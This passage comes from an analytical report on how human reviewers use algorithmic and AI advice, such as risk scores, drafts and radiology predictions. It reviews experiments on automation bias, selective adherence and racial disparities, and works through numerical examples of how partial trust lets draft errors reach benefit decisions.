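| Source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan-Dutch name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 6.2% | 12.9% | 6.7 points |
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | 1.0 point |
| Both combined | 8.6% | 12.3% | 3.7 points |

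Overall, the odds that participants would follow the low score were 1.50 times as high when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name. The evidence for this difference is weak. The p-value is .042 in a one-sided test, which counts only chance differences in the predicted direction, and .083 in a two-sided test, which counts chance differences in either direction.

Most of the difference came from people who thought a human expert had produced the score. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 226 people, so the 6.7-point gap amounts to about 15 people, compared with about two among those who saw an algorithm's score. But the difference between the two gaps was not significant either, so the experiment can't show that people discriminate less when the advice comes from an algorithm. It gives some evidence that people follow advice selectively, but very little that they do so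 when the advice comes from an algorithm.

The 1,345 civil servants who did the task in Study 3 followed the algorithm less than they followed the expert. The ethnic pattern also reversed, as they were less likely to let the low-scored teacher go if she had a Moroccan-Dutch name.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had peaked shortly before. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their benefits, which ruined many families. Many of the parents had an immigrant background, and an algorithm used to select claims for closer checks had treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Civil servants who had followed the news might well have become warier both of algorithms and of penalising someone with a Moroccan-Dutch name.

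The explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it. Study 3 differed from Study 2 in both participants and timing, and no civil servants did the task before the scandal. Civil servants may have more training on discrimination than the general public, or may be more careful about how their survey answers look. The difference in Study 2 was also small enough that it may have been due to chance, in which case there was no pattern for the scandal to reverse. *How is AI affecting public sector decision makers?*, a summary from Busuioc's university, VU Amsterdam, reports that the three studies found selective adherence but omits that the civil servants showed the opposite.

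If the scandal did change how civil servants responded, selective adherence may depend on what is in the news. An agency could find none in the year after a scandal and a good deal five years later. A reversal would not mean that reviewers had become fair, either. A caseworker who opened every Moroccan-Dutch claimant's file but signed everyone else's letters unread would still be scrutinising selectively, and the errors she missed would affect the other claimants.

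### Why the teacher experiments say little about drafts

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by asking whether people followed the algorithm more than the human expert. By that standard, a caseworker who signed every letter unread, whether a person or an AI had written it, would show no automation bias. The almost equal figures in Study 1 are good evidence that people didn't defer to the algorithm because it was an algorithm. They don't measure how much a low score influenced people, because comparing the two sources cancels out any influence they share. Measuring that would require a group who read the evaluations without a score.

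The experiments also put the contrary evidence next to the score, so they couldn't test whether people would look for it. A caseworker reviewing a letter has to decide whether to open the file, and a stereotype could affect that decision as well as her conclusion. Selective adherence might therefore be stronger in her job than in the experiments.

Participants also made the choice themselves, as in the Los Angeles study, instead of approving a finished ruling. The teachers were fictional, so there was no correct answer. If the score really was 95 percent accurate, the few who followed it may have made the better decision.

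The results count against one argument for the strong version of the rubber-stamping worry, that a machine's apparent authority is enough to make people comply. Nearly nine in ten people overrode a supposedly 95 percent accurate score when they had a written reason to.

### Police officers and escape routes

People might also follow advice selectively because it matches their own assessment of the case. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested this with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case they chose one of two locations to help seal off the area, and a mock AI system, modelled on a tool the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them.

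Interviews with officers had established which location would seem right to the police. Cash machine robbers, for example, almost always escape in fast cars on a highway, so the location near the highway matched police judgment and the other conflicted with it. Some officers also read a short explanation, such as that robbery suspects often flee by highway. They rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, and these were the averages across 294 responses:

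| Recommendation | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted with police judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched police judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted recommendations more when they matched the officers' own judgment (p = .003), while explanations made no significant difference. They were also more likely to follow recommendations they trusted. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already thought, rather than blindly.

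The effect on trust is modest. Even unexplained recommendations that conflicted with police judgment scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The two groups without explanations differed about as much in their general trust in technology, by a little under 0.6 points, as in their trust in the recommendations. Selten and colleagues note that the recommendations may have caused the difference in general trust.

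The link between trust and behaviour is weaker still. In the study's statistical model, one extra point of trust raised the odds of following a recommendation by about 28 percent. Officers trusted matching recommendations only 0.38 points more than conflicting ones, which would raise the odds by about 10 percent. If they followed 70 in 100 conflicting recommendations, that extra trust would lead them to follow about 72 in 100 matching ones. The real difference could be much larger, because an officer who already thinks the robbers will take the highway would go there without any advice, but in that case the AI has not influenced the officer.

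To tell whether a recommendation influenced officers or just matched their own judgment, researchers need to know where officers would go without one. The experiment originally included a group who received no recommendation, but Selten and colleagues left it out of the analysis because it didn't fit their hypotheses. That group would have been the most useful for judging whether a draft can sway an experienced reviewer towards the wrong answer.

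In mental health care, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) similarly found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when the recommendations agreed with expert judgment.

### A judgment is not a stereotype

A caseworker who rejects a recommended refusal because she has read the doctor's note is following advice selectively, and so is one who accepts it because of the claimant's surname. An agency hopes its reviewers will do the first. The police experiment varied whether the advice fitted the facts of the case as an officer would see them, while the teacher experiment varied a name that had no bearing on teaching.

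It can be reasonable to trust advice less when it conflicts with one's own assessment. Suppose that drafts to grant or refuse a claim are right 90 percent of the time, that the caseworker's first assessment is right 80 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. These are the results for 100 claims:

| | Draft right | Draft wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 72 | 8 |
| Caseworker wrong | 18 | 2 |

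When she agrees with the draft, it is right in 72 of 74 cases, or 97 percent. When she disagrees, it is right in 18 of 26, or 69 percent. She therefore has good reason to be more suspicious of drafts she disagrees with, and to reopen the file. But if she rejected all 26 without doing so, she would correct eight errors and wrongly override 18 correct drafts, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to overrule a draft.

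The calculation holds only if she has assessed the claim. If she has only a hunch based on the claimant's name, the draft's agreement with it is no evidence that the draft is right. Her errors and the AI's must also be independent. An AI trained on years of her colleagues' decisions may have picked up assumptions she shares with them, in which case its agreement with her is weaker evidence than it seems. Selten and colleagues warn that officers won't correct an AI's errors when those errors match their own biases.

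It can be hard to tell a judgment from a stereotype. The officers' belief that cash machine robbers flee by highway is a generalisation about a type of offender. It differs from a stereotype about Moroccan-Dutch teachers because it comes from relevant experience and bears directly on where to send a patrol car. But a caseworker might also say her suspicion of young men who leave warehouse jobs comes from experience. Her agency could only find out whether she is right by checking how these men's claims turn out.

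*How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied verbatim transcripts of child welfare workers discussing whether the government should intervene in a family. The workers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score differed from their own decision, they said that the algorithm relied too much on past data and particular risk factors and lacked information about the context. They were unlikely to change their decisions to match the score.

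This is some of the best evidence against the strong version of the worry, because the workers were handling real families and talked their decisions through. It is less clear that they were evaluating the scores. A risk score leaves out as much context when it agrees with the caseworker as when it disagrees. If the workers raised this limitation only when they disagreed, they were using it to defend a decision they had already made. Eiermann and colleagues seem to take this view, since they describe the workers as rationalising the differences.

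### Risk scores and race

Two experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen measured how much an algorithm's influence depends on the race of the person it assesses. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) recruited 554 people online and showed each one profiles of 25 real criminal defendants. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to be rearrested or miss court if released before trial. One group also saw an algorithm's risk score. The profiles included each defendant's race and gender, which the algorithm did not use.

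Green and Chen calculated the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

This measure is the weight of advice, calculated with an unaided group's average in place of the person's own first estimate. Its mean was 0.61, well above the usual 0.39. Participants also repeated the score exactly in 41 percent of their estimates.

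| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was lower than the unaided estimate | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Influence when the score was higher than the unaided estimate | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Estimates above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Estimates below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

A low score lowered people's risk estimates about equally for both races, but a high score raised them more when the defendant was black (p = .02). When people departed from the score, they were also more likely to go above it for black defendants and below it for white ones.

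Measured in predicted risk, the differences were small. High scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a gap that could be due to chance (p = .076). The gap was clearly significant when Green and Chen analysed each estimate separately, but that analysis treats many estimates of the same defendant as independent. The score also made people more accurate about defendants of both races. For both groups, it moved the false alarm rate about 39 percent of the way from the unaided group's rate to the algorithm's lower rate.

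Racial prejudice explains only part of the pattern. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, race predicted how much the score influenced people, but so did a violent charge and the number of previous convictions. Once Green and Chen controlled for the defendant's age, charge and record, race was not significantly linked to whether people went above or below the score. People went above the score for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, although the algorithm had already taken these into account. Black defendants had longer records on average, so counting a record twice raised their estimated risk more.

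A caseworker could make the same mistake without holding any stereotype. Suppose a draft recommends refusing a claim partly because the claimant has broken the rules before. She then reads about the earlier violations in his file, takes them as further evidence, and becomes more confident in the refusal. If one group has more violations on file, perhaps because the agency used to check that group more often, her double-counting will mainly affect that group, even if names are removed from the files.

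Participants' reports of how much they had relied on the score generally matched its measured influence, which is more encouraging than the self-reports of people who discussed charitable donations with an AI. But their ratings of the algorithm's fairness were not significantly related to the difference in its false alarm rates for black and white defendants. It may therefore be worth asking reviewers whether they rely heavily on the drafts, but it probably isn't worth asking them whether the drafts are fair.

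The participants were not judges, and studies of Kentucky court records differ on whether judges' use of risk scores widened racial disparities or left them unchanged.

### Does a pre-filled answer make the disparity worse?

In the second experiment of *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked 1,156 people to assess 40 defendants each and varied how those who received a score saw it. One group simply saw the score beside the profile. Another gave their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the score. A third learned after each estimate what the defendant had done, and a fourth saw an explanation of the score. A fifth group found the algorithm's answer already selected on the form and could submit it unchanged, which is the closest of these conditions to draft review.

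Racial disparities appeared in all five groups. The table shows their size in the three groups where Green and Chen describe them in most detail. The first measure is how much more a high score influenced estimates for black defendants than for white defendants. The second is how much further above the score people's estimates were, on average, for black defendants.

| How people saw the score | Gap in influence | Gap in distance from the score |
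|---|---|---|
| Beside the profile | 0.38 | 2.3 points |
| Beside the profile, with the true outcome afterwards | 0.38 | 4.1 points |
| After giving their own estimate | 0.07 | 0.6 points |

Among people who simply saw the score, a high score had an influence of 0.50 for black defendants, which means they gave it as much weight as their own view. For white defendants the influence was only 0.12, so they almost ignored it. An average of the two would look like ordinary advice discounting.

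The pre-filled answer didn't remove the disparity. The gap in influence was not significant in that group, but people still adjusted the answer upwards for black defendants and downwards for white ones (p < .000001). This difference could not have existed if they had submitted every pre-filled answer unchanged, so they were not rubber-stamping everything, and their changes contributed to the disparity.

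Giving an estimate first reduced both gaps the most. The first comparison is slightly unfair, because Green and Chen measured influence in this group from each person's own first estimate, so any racial bias already in that estimate would not count as influence from the score. The second measure doesn't have this problem, and on that measure the gap was about three-quarters smaller than when people simply saw the score. An agency might therefore get fairer reviews by asking caseworkers to record a decision before they open the draft, although the same precaution did little to help people correct wrong verdicts in Agudo's experiments.

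The harm from feedback is more surprising, since learning the outcome of each case ought to help people improve. Green and Chen found that people changed their approach after the first case. A defendant either violates the terms of release or doesn't, and after seeing one result, many people began to give estimates near 0 or 100 percent. They matched the score less often, were less accurate and treated black and white defendants more differently. An agency that tells caseworkers which of their decisions a tribunal overturned may need to give results for groups of similar cases, so that caseworkers don't draw a lesson from each one.

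### When the system itself discriminates

In these experiments, the bias came from how people used the advice. The advice itself may also discriminate, and much of the case for human review rests on the hope that reviewers will correct it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI programmed to be fair or one programmed to discriminate.

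The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, according to a summary by the European Commission's policy unit, EU Policy Lab (2025). If they had been checking the recommendations for discrimination, they should have rejected more of the biased ones. In an earlier account of the same study, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, which makes this null result more troubling for human review than blind obedience would be.

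The participants can't have ignored the AI completely, because their decisions showed less gender bias when it was fair. But their own biases still affected the outcome. In interviews, they described putting their company's interests ahead of fairness, which may explain why many didn't look for discrimination. A benefits caseworker doesn't have a company's profits to protect, but she may be under pressure to clear a backlog, and deciding a claim doesn't require her to compare how the system treats different groups. She sees one letter at a time, so she may miss bias that she would notice if she compared 50 of them.

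This study and the others since 2024 used different tasks from the teacher experiment, so none directly replicates it. The evidence that people follow advice more readily when it matches their own judgment now includes studies of police officers and psychologists. Evidence that they do the same when advice matches an ethnic stereotype is less consistent, and the largest Dutch experiment suggests the opposite. The European results are more practical for an agency. A fairer drafting tool could reduce discrimination even if reviewers never notice the improvement, but reviewers can reintroduce some of the discrimination when they change its drafts.

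## Can reviewers trust a system too little and too much at once?

The same reviewer can trust a drafting tool too much and too little in one batch, by signing wrong drafts and rejecting correct ones. This makes it hard to treat trust as a single quantity.

Suppose a caseworker reviews 100 drafts, of which 90 are right. She approves 81 of the right ones and nine of the ten wrong ones. She has wrongly overridden nine drafts and missed nine errors, so 18 claims go wrong. If she had signed everything unread, only ten would have. But her approval rate is 90 percent, the same as a perfect reviewer's, so her supervisor may conclude that she trusts the system the right amount.

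A reviewer who approves 90 percent of correct drafts and 90 percent of incorrect ones can't tell them apart, and telling her to trust the system more or less wouldn't solve this. If she trusted it more, she would wrongly override fewer drafts but miss more errors, and trusting it less would have the opposite effect.

The Los Angeles caseworkers had much the same difficulty with simple recommendations. They rejected some of their chatbot's correct suggestions and were misled by many of its wrong ones. That 2026 experiment shows both problems because it separates the results for correct and wrong suggestions, whereas many studies report only how often people follow the AI.

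### Who switches, and which way

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both over-reliance on AI and aversion to it in national security decisions. They expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid it, people who know a little to over-rely on it, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should.

About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then saw a simple recommendation, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could switch their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation would be right.

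As Horowitz and Kahn had predicted, people with an intermediate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers in response to its recommendation. They switched 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. These rates understate the AI's influence, because about half the time its recommendation would have matched a person's first answer, leaving no reason to switch. When the recommendation differed, people probably switched between 30 and 50 percent of the time.

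The rates don't show who trusted the AI too much or too little, though. The least knowledgeable people switched more often than the most knowledgeable, so it is odd to call the first group averse and the second balanced. Because the recommendations were as likely to be wrong as right, following more or fewer of them would not in itself have made anyone more accurate.

Among participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds, those with the least AI background corrected a mistake only about half the times they switched answers. The other half of the time, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those with the most background corrected a mistake nearly 70 percent of the times they switched. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose which recommendations to follow. An agency that measured only how many recommendations people followed would miss this difference.

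### Changing the wrong predictions

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, came closer to draft review by giving people a form with a numeric prediction already filled in. Their 292 participants in Switzerland predicted how American students had ranked on a maths test, the task used in the 2016 experiments on modifiable algorithms. Participants chose between predictions from a statistical model and predictions from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the predictions unchanged, while the other could adjust them freely.

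Letting people adjust the model's predictions raised the share of choices in its favour from 66 to 73 percent and their confidence in what they submitted from 41 to 48 out of 100. But their average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

Few participants were rubber-stamping. They changed 63 percent of the predictions, although submitting one unchanged took no effort. But they chose poorly which ones to change. The table compares the worst quarter of the predictions, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, with the rest.

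| | Smaller errors | Largest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that people changed | 64% | 60% |
| Average size of a change, in percentiles | 11.3 | 9.6 |

People were slightly less likely to change the worst predictions, and when they did, they made smaller changes than they made to predictions that needed less correction. Even if every change had been in the right direction, an average change of 9.6 percentiles would have left a typical large error at 16 percentiles or more.

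The participants weren't necessarily careless. They saw the same nine facts about each student as the model used, so nothing on the screen would have shown that a student had done far better than those facts suggested, and they had no equivalent of page 14 to check. A caseworker who opens the file has a better chance of finding the worst errors, but one who edits the letter without opening it is in the same position as these participants.

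### Counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists can trust an AI both too little and too much while reading a single X-ray. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess past patients with and without an AI's numeric predictions, such as a 30 percent chance of a given abnormality. The AI was an academic system from 2019 that used only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

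The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They hadn't ignored it, since the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent. To find out what had gone wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the estimates:

log odds of final estimate = b × AI's evidence + d × log odds of own estimate

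The odds are the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and taking logs lets the evidence from the AI be added to the evidence from the radiologist's own reading. Someone who combined the two perfectly would give the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d) a weight of 1 each. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, so they gave the AI much too little weight compared with their own reading. The 0.26 is a weight on evidence, so it isn't directly comparable with a weight of advice.

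If their only mistake had been adjusting too little, the AI would still have helped, because someone who moves partway toward the right answer ends up closer to it than someone who doesn't move.

The radiologists' second mistake was to behave as though the AI's prediction were independent of their own. The prediction is based on the same image the radiologist looks at, so it partly repeats what she has already seen, and she should respond only to what it adds.

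A hypothetical example shows why this does harm. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have an abnormality. A shadow appears on 200 of the X-rays, and 80 of those patients have the abnormality, so a radiologist who sees the shadow correctly estimates a 40 percent chance of abnormality. The AI also detects the shadow, but it can separate those 200 patients into two equal groups, and it correctly gives one group a 50 percent chance and the other a 30 percent chance. It gives everyone without a shadow a 2.5 percent chance.

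Suppose the radiologist sees a shadow, estimates a 40 percent chance of an abnormality, and learns that the AI predicts 30 percent. The AI gives that figure only to patients with the fainter kind of shadow, so she should lower her estimate to 30 percent. But if she treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, she will compare it with the 10 percent of all patients who have the abnormality. Because 30 percent is higher, she will take it as new evidence that this patient is ill and raise her estimate, counting the same shadow twice.

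If she gave the AI's prediction full weight, it would multiply her odds by (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (10 ÷ 90), or 3.86, and raise her estimate from 40 to 72 percent. With a b of 0.26, the multiplier is 3.86 to the power of 0.26, or 1.42, and her estimate rises only to 49 percent. The table assumes that she gives her own reading full weight.

| How she uses the AI's prediction | Final estimate | Distance from the correct 30% |
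|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40% | 10 points |
| Recognises the overlap, but gives it a weight of 0.26 | 37% | 7 points |
| Treats it as independent, with a weight of 0.26 | 49% | 19 points |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 72% | 42 points |

Giving the AI too little weight limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it, because any weight above zero leaves the reviewer further from the correct answer than she would have been without the AI.

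Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' actual assessments by what would have happened if the radiologists had treated the AI as independent. They then measured how much the AI had changed the average error, the distance between the estimate and the specialists' verdict.

| Treating the AI as independent would | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Point the right way without overstating the evidence | 25% | −9.5 points |
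| Point the right way but overstate the evidence | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Point the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 points |

The gains in the first row almost exactly cancel the losses in the other two, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference on average. The account of the two mistakes depends on the equation, though the equation fitted the data far better than the two alternatives the researchers tested. Even if the equation is wrong, radiologists became less accurate when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and more accurate when it predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent.

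A sceptical caseworker could make this mistake too. If the AI wrote its draft from the same form she has just read, giving the draft even a little weight pushes her further towards a refusal that the form had already suggested.

Both parts of this picture have some support. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI too little weight. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data on the 227 radiologists and found that, among those who were equally accurate without AI, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy tended to improve more with it. We would expect this if the benefit depends on knowing when to defer to the AI. However, the link was not statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses, and it doesn't show that training people to judge their own accuracy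 would help.

### Are people and AI better together?

If reviewers trust an AI too little in some cases and too much in others, a person working with the AI could do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments to test this. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, usually a recommendation or prediction. The results are reported as Hedges' g, which, like Cohen's d, expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

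| Person and AI together, compared with | Difference in performance (g) |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average an organisation would have done better by using either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. The combination beat both only where people alone were better than the AI.

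Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73 percent accurate at each of two tasks. People classifying birds were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they must have rejected four more of the AI's correct answers than of its wrong ones.

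The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost accuracy on decisions (g = −0.27) and showed a small average gain on creating content (g = 0.19) that could have been due to chance. A refusal letter involves both, so a caseworker might improve the wording of the AI's letter and still make the decision in it worse.

These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and today's systems outperform people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, reviewers will more often be checking systems that outperform them, as the people checking hotel reviews were, and their changes will more often do net harm. Reviewers would still be useful, because the experiments measured performance on the task and not whether anyone could take responsibility for the result.

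The experiments may also have understated how well people can work with AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, human–AI combinations scored 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally, so the evidence that feedback helps is tentative. That evidence was stronger where the AI also explained its answers. Without feedback, explanations were associated with clear losses (−0.31), perhaps because people couldn't learn which explanations to believe.

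This is less reassuring for an agency, because its caseworkers rarely learn which of their letters were wrong. The experiments that gave participants no feedback are therefore probably the better guide to their work.

### What agreement rates hide in a hospital

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as they used an AI tool on more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The AI either flagged a scan or left it unflagged. Radiologists agreed with it on 84 percent of flagged scans and 97 percent of unflagged ones. At first they rejected 30 percent of the flags, but by the second year only 12 percent.

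This could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust a good system or had stopped checking it. If 12 percent of the flags were false alarms, a radiologist who rejected 12 percent of them might have judged every flag correctly, or might have dangerously dismissed that many genuine clots. The figures group the scans by the AI's prediction, not by whether it was right, so they can't separate missed AI errors from wrong overrides.

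Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they were seeing very different patients, they can't all have been right, so a hospital-wide agreement rate probably averages over people who trust the AI too much and people who trust it too little. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, though survival depends on many things besides how a scan is read.

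### Bankers with the final say

The best case for letting a person make the final decision comes from a study at a German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 of the bank's advisers to assess ten personal loans each as possible investments for customers. For each loan, the adviser rated the risk and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating, on a seven-level scale, and made a final recommendation. The advisers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .23).

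The study included only 27 bankers, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. Still, the result counts against the view that experts with the final say will inevitably ruin good advice.

The bankers' overrides introduced slightly more errors than they corrected, so the results don't show that the bankers knew when to overrule the AI. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's 30 percent of the time. Because a loan either defaults or doesn't, exactly one of the two was right in each disagreement. Accuracy fell by 3 points, so the bankers must have been right in roughly 13 or 14 of every 30 disagreements and wrong in the rest. If the AI was right on 70 percent of these loans, as it was for the ten that the bank later offered to customers, the bankers also missed about half of its errors.

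The bankers also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They judged each loan before seeing the AI's rating, and could earn ten euros for a correct recommendation. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation on whether to invest so that the bankers could not passively accept it, whereas a referee in Nevada receives the AI's whole draft ruling.

In the second stage of the study, the bank's customers made real investment decisions after receiving advice from either the AI alone or a banker working with it. They followed the joint advice more closely, particularly on risky loans, and were better off as a result. A further online experiment suggested that people did so because a human's involvement made them more comfortable, rather than because they thought the advice was more accurate. A claimant may likewise accept a refusal more easily when a caseworker has signed it, whether or not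 the caseworker found anything to correct.

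## Which errors reach the final decision under partial trust?

A caseworker's signature may reassure a claimant even if the caseworker has left some of the AI draft's errors in place. Four invented examples show which errors remain when reviewers only partly trust the drafts. The numbers are simple to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real agency's error rate.

### A draft that always leans low

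In the first example, 1,000 people apply for home care and each needs 20 hours a week. An AI tool drafts every assessment and always proposes 15 hours. Each claimant has a different assessor, who makes an estimate before reading the draft. These estimates average 20 hours, with a random spread (standard deviation) of 4. They follow a bell curve and are independent of one another. Every assessor then gives the draft a weight of 0.3, a typical figure for advice, so the average award is

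0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 15 = 18.5 hours

The random spread falls to 0.7 × 4, or 2.8 hours, because all the assessors move towards the same number. The typical error in a case combines this spread with the average shortfall of 1.5 hours. Measured as the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared error, it is

√(2.8² + 1.5²) = about 3.2 hours

Without the draft it would be 4 hours. An evaluation that measured accuracy case by case would therefore conclude that the drafts help.

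But the claimants together lose 1,500 hours a week. Without the drafts, some would get too much care and others too little, but the total would usually be within about 250 hours of the 20,000 they need, because random errors largely cancel over many cases. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if a draft is wrong by b hours and assessors give it a weight of w, they pass on an average error of w × b. Discounting the draft reduces this error but doesn't remove it unless w is 0.

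Choosing the most accurate weight doesn't remove it either. In this example, the weight that minimises the typical error is 0.39, which happens to match the average in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. At that weight, the claimants would lose 1,950 hours.

The result depends on the assessors' own estimates being correct on average. If those estimates averaged 22 hours, the final awards would average 19.9, and the draft's error would almost cancel the assessors'. This could happen by chance, but an agency would have to measure both errors to know.

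### The same average with rubber-stamping

The second example has the same claimants, drafts and first estimates, but the assessors adopt a random 30 percent of the drafts without checking them and ignore the rest. The average weight is still 0.3 and the claimants still lose 1,500 hours in total, but the loss now falls on 300 people, who each get 5 hours too few.

| Per 1,000 claimants | No draft | Every assessor moves 30 percent of the way | Assessors adopt 30 percent of drafts |
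|---|---|---|---|
| Average award | 20 hours | 18.5 hours | 18.5 hours |
| Total hours lost | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Typical error | 4.0 hours | 3.2 hours | 4.3 hours |
| People more than 4 hours short | 159 | 186 | 411 |
| People more than 4 hours over | 159 | 25 | 111 |

Rubber-stamping 30 percent of files gives the drafts the same average weight as moderate discounting, but it makes the typical decision less accurate than it would be without a draft. The agency could check for rubber-stamping by looking for awards that exactly match the draft, although a match doesn't prove that the assessor failed to check the draft.

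The last two rows show who benefits from the greater accuracy in the first example. Large overpayments become much rarer, but slightly more people receive far too little care. The drafts save the agency money but leave some claimants worse off, and a single measure of accuracy does not show this.

### Correcting some drafts and spoiling others

In the third example, reviewers check 1,000 drafts of decisions to grant or refuse a claim. Of these, 100 are wrong, and reviewers correct half of them. Approving every draft would leave 100 errors. Reviewers miss 50 errors and add one each time they override a correct draft. If all errors count equally, reviewing is better than approving everything only when reviewers override fewer than 50 of the 900 correct drafts, or about 5.6 percent.

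The general limit is

share of correct drafts spoiled < share of wrong drafts corrected × number wrong ÷ number correct

Better drafts make this limit stricter. If only 20 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong and reviewers still corrected half of them, review would reduce errors only if reviewers spoiled nine or fewer of the 980 correct drafts. An agency that buys a more accurate tool may therefore need more careful reviewers to justify letting them change the drafts.

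Counting overrides can't show whether reviewers meet this standard. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right 66.7 percent of the time and people follow it 66.7 percent of the time, but their final accuracy can range from 33.3 to 100 percent.

The 5.6 percent limit also changes if some errors matter more than others. Suppose the reviewers' corrections all reverse wrongful refusals, while their wrong overrides all result in payments to people who don't qualify. If the agency considers a wrongful refusal twice as harmful as a wrongful payment, reviewers could wrongly override almost 100 correct drafts, or about 11 percent, before doing net harm.

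### Correcting one group's errors more often

In the fourth example, the AI drafts 50 wrongful refusals in each of two groups of 500 claimants. All the other drafts are correct, and reviewers leave them unchanged. Reviewers correct 60 percent of the wrongful refusals in one group and 30 percent in the other.

| | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in the drafts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
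| Corrected by reviewers | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Remaining | 20 | 35 | 55 |

Reviewers removed almost half of the errors but created a disparity between the groups that the drafts didn't have. Selective adherence could produce this pattern, although the evidence that it follows ethnic stereotypes is mixed. Signing every draft or abolishing review would make the groups equal again, but it would add 30 wrongful refusals in the first group and 15 in the second. It would be better to find out why reviewers catch fewer of the second group's errors.

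*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) gives a stronger example, in which a person using an algorithm has a lower average error than the person or the algorithm alone, but produces a larger gap between groups than either does. An agency that checked only average error would rate the combination best.

Removing group membership from the AI's data may not make the final decision fairer. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a person who starts with an exaggerated belief about how two groups differ. A prediction that ignores group membership can change the person's view of everyone without correcting that belief, whereas separate predictions for each group can correct it.

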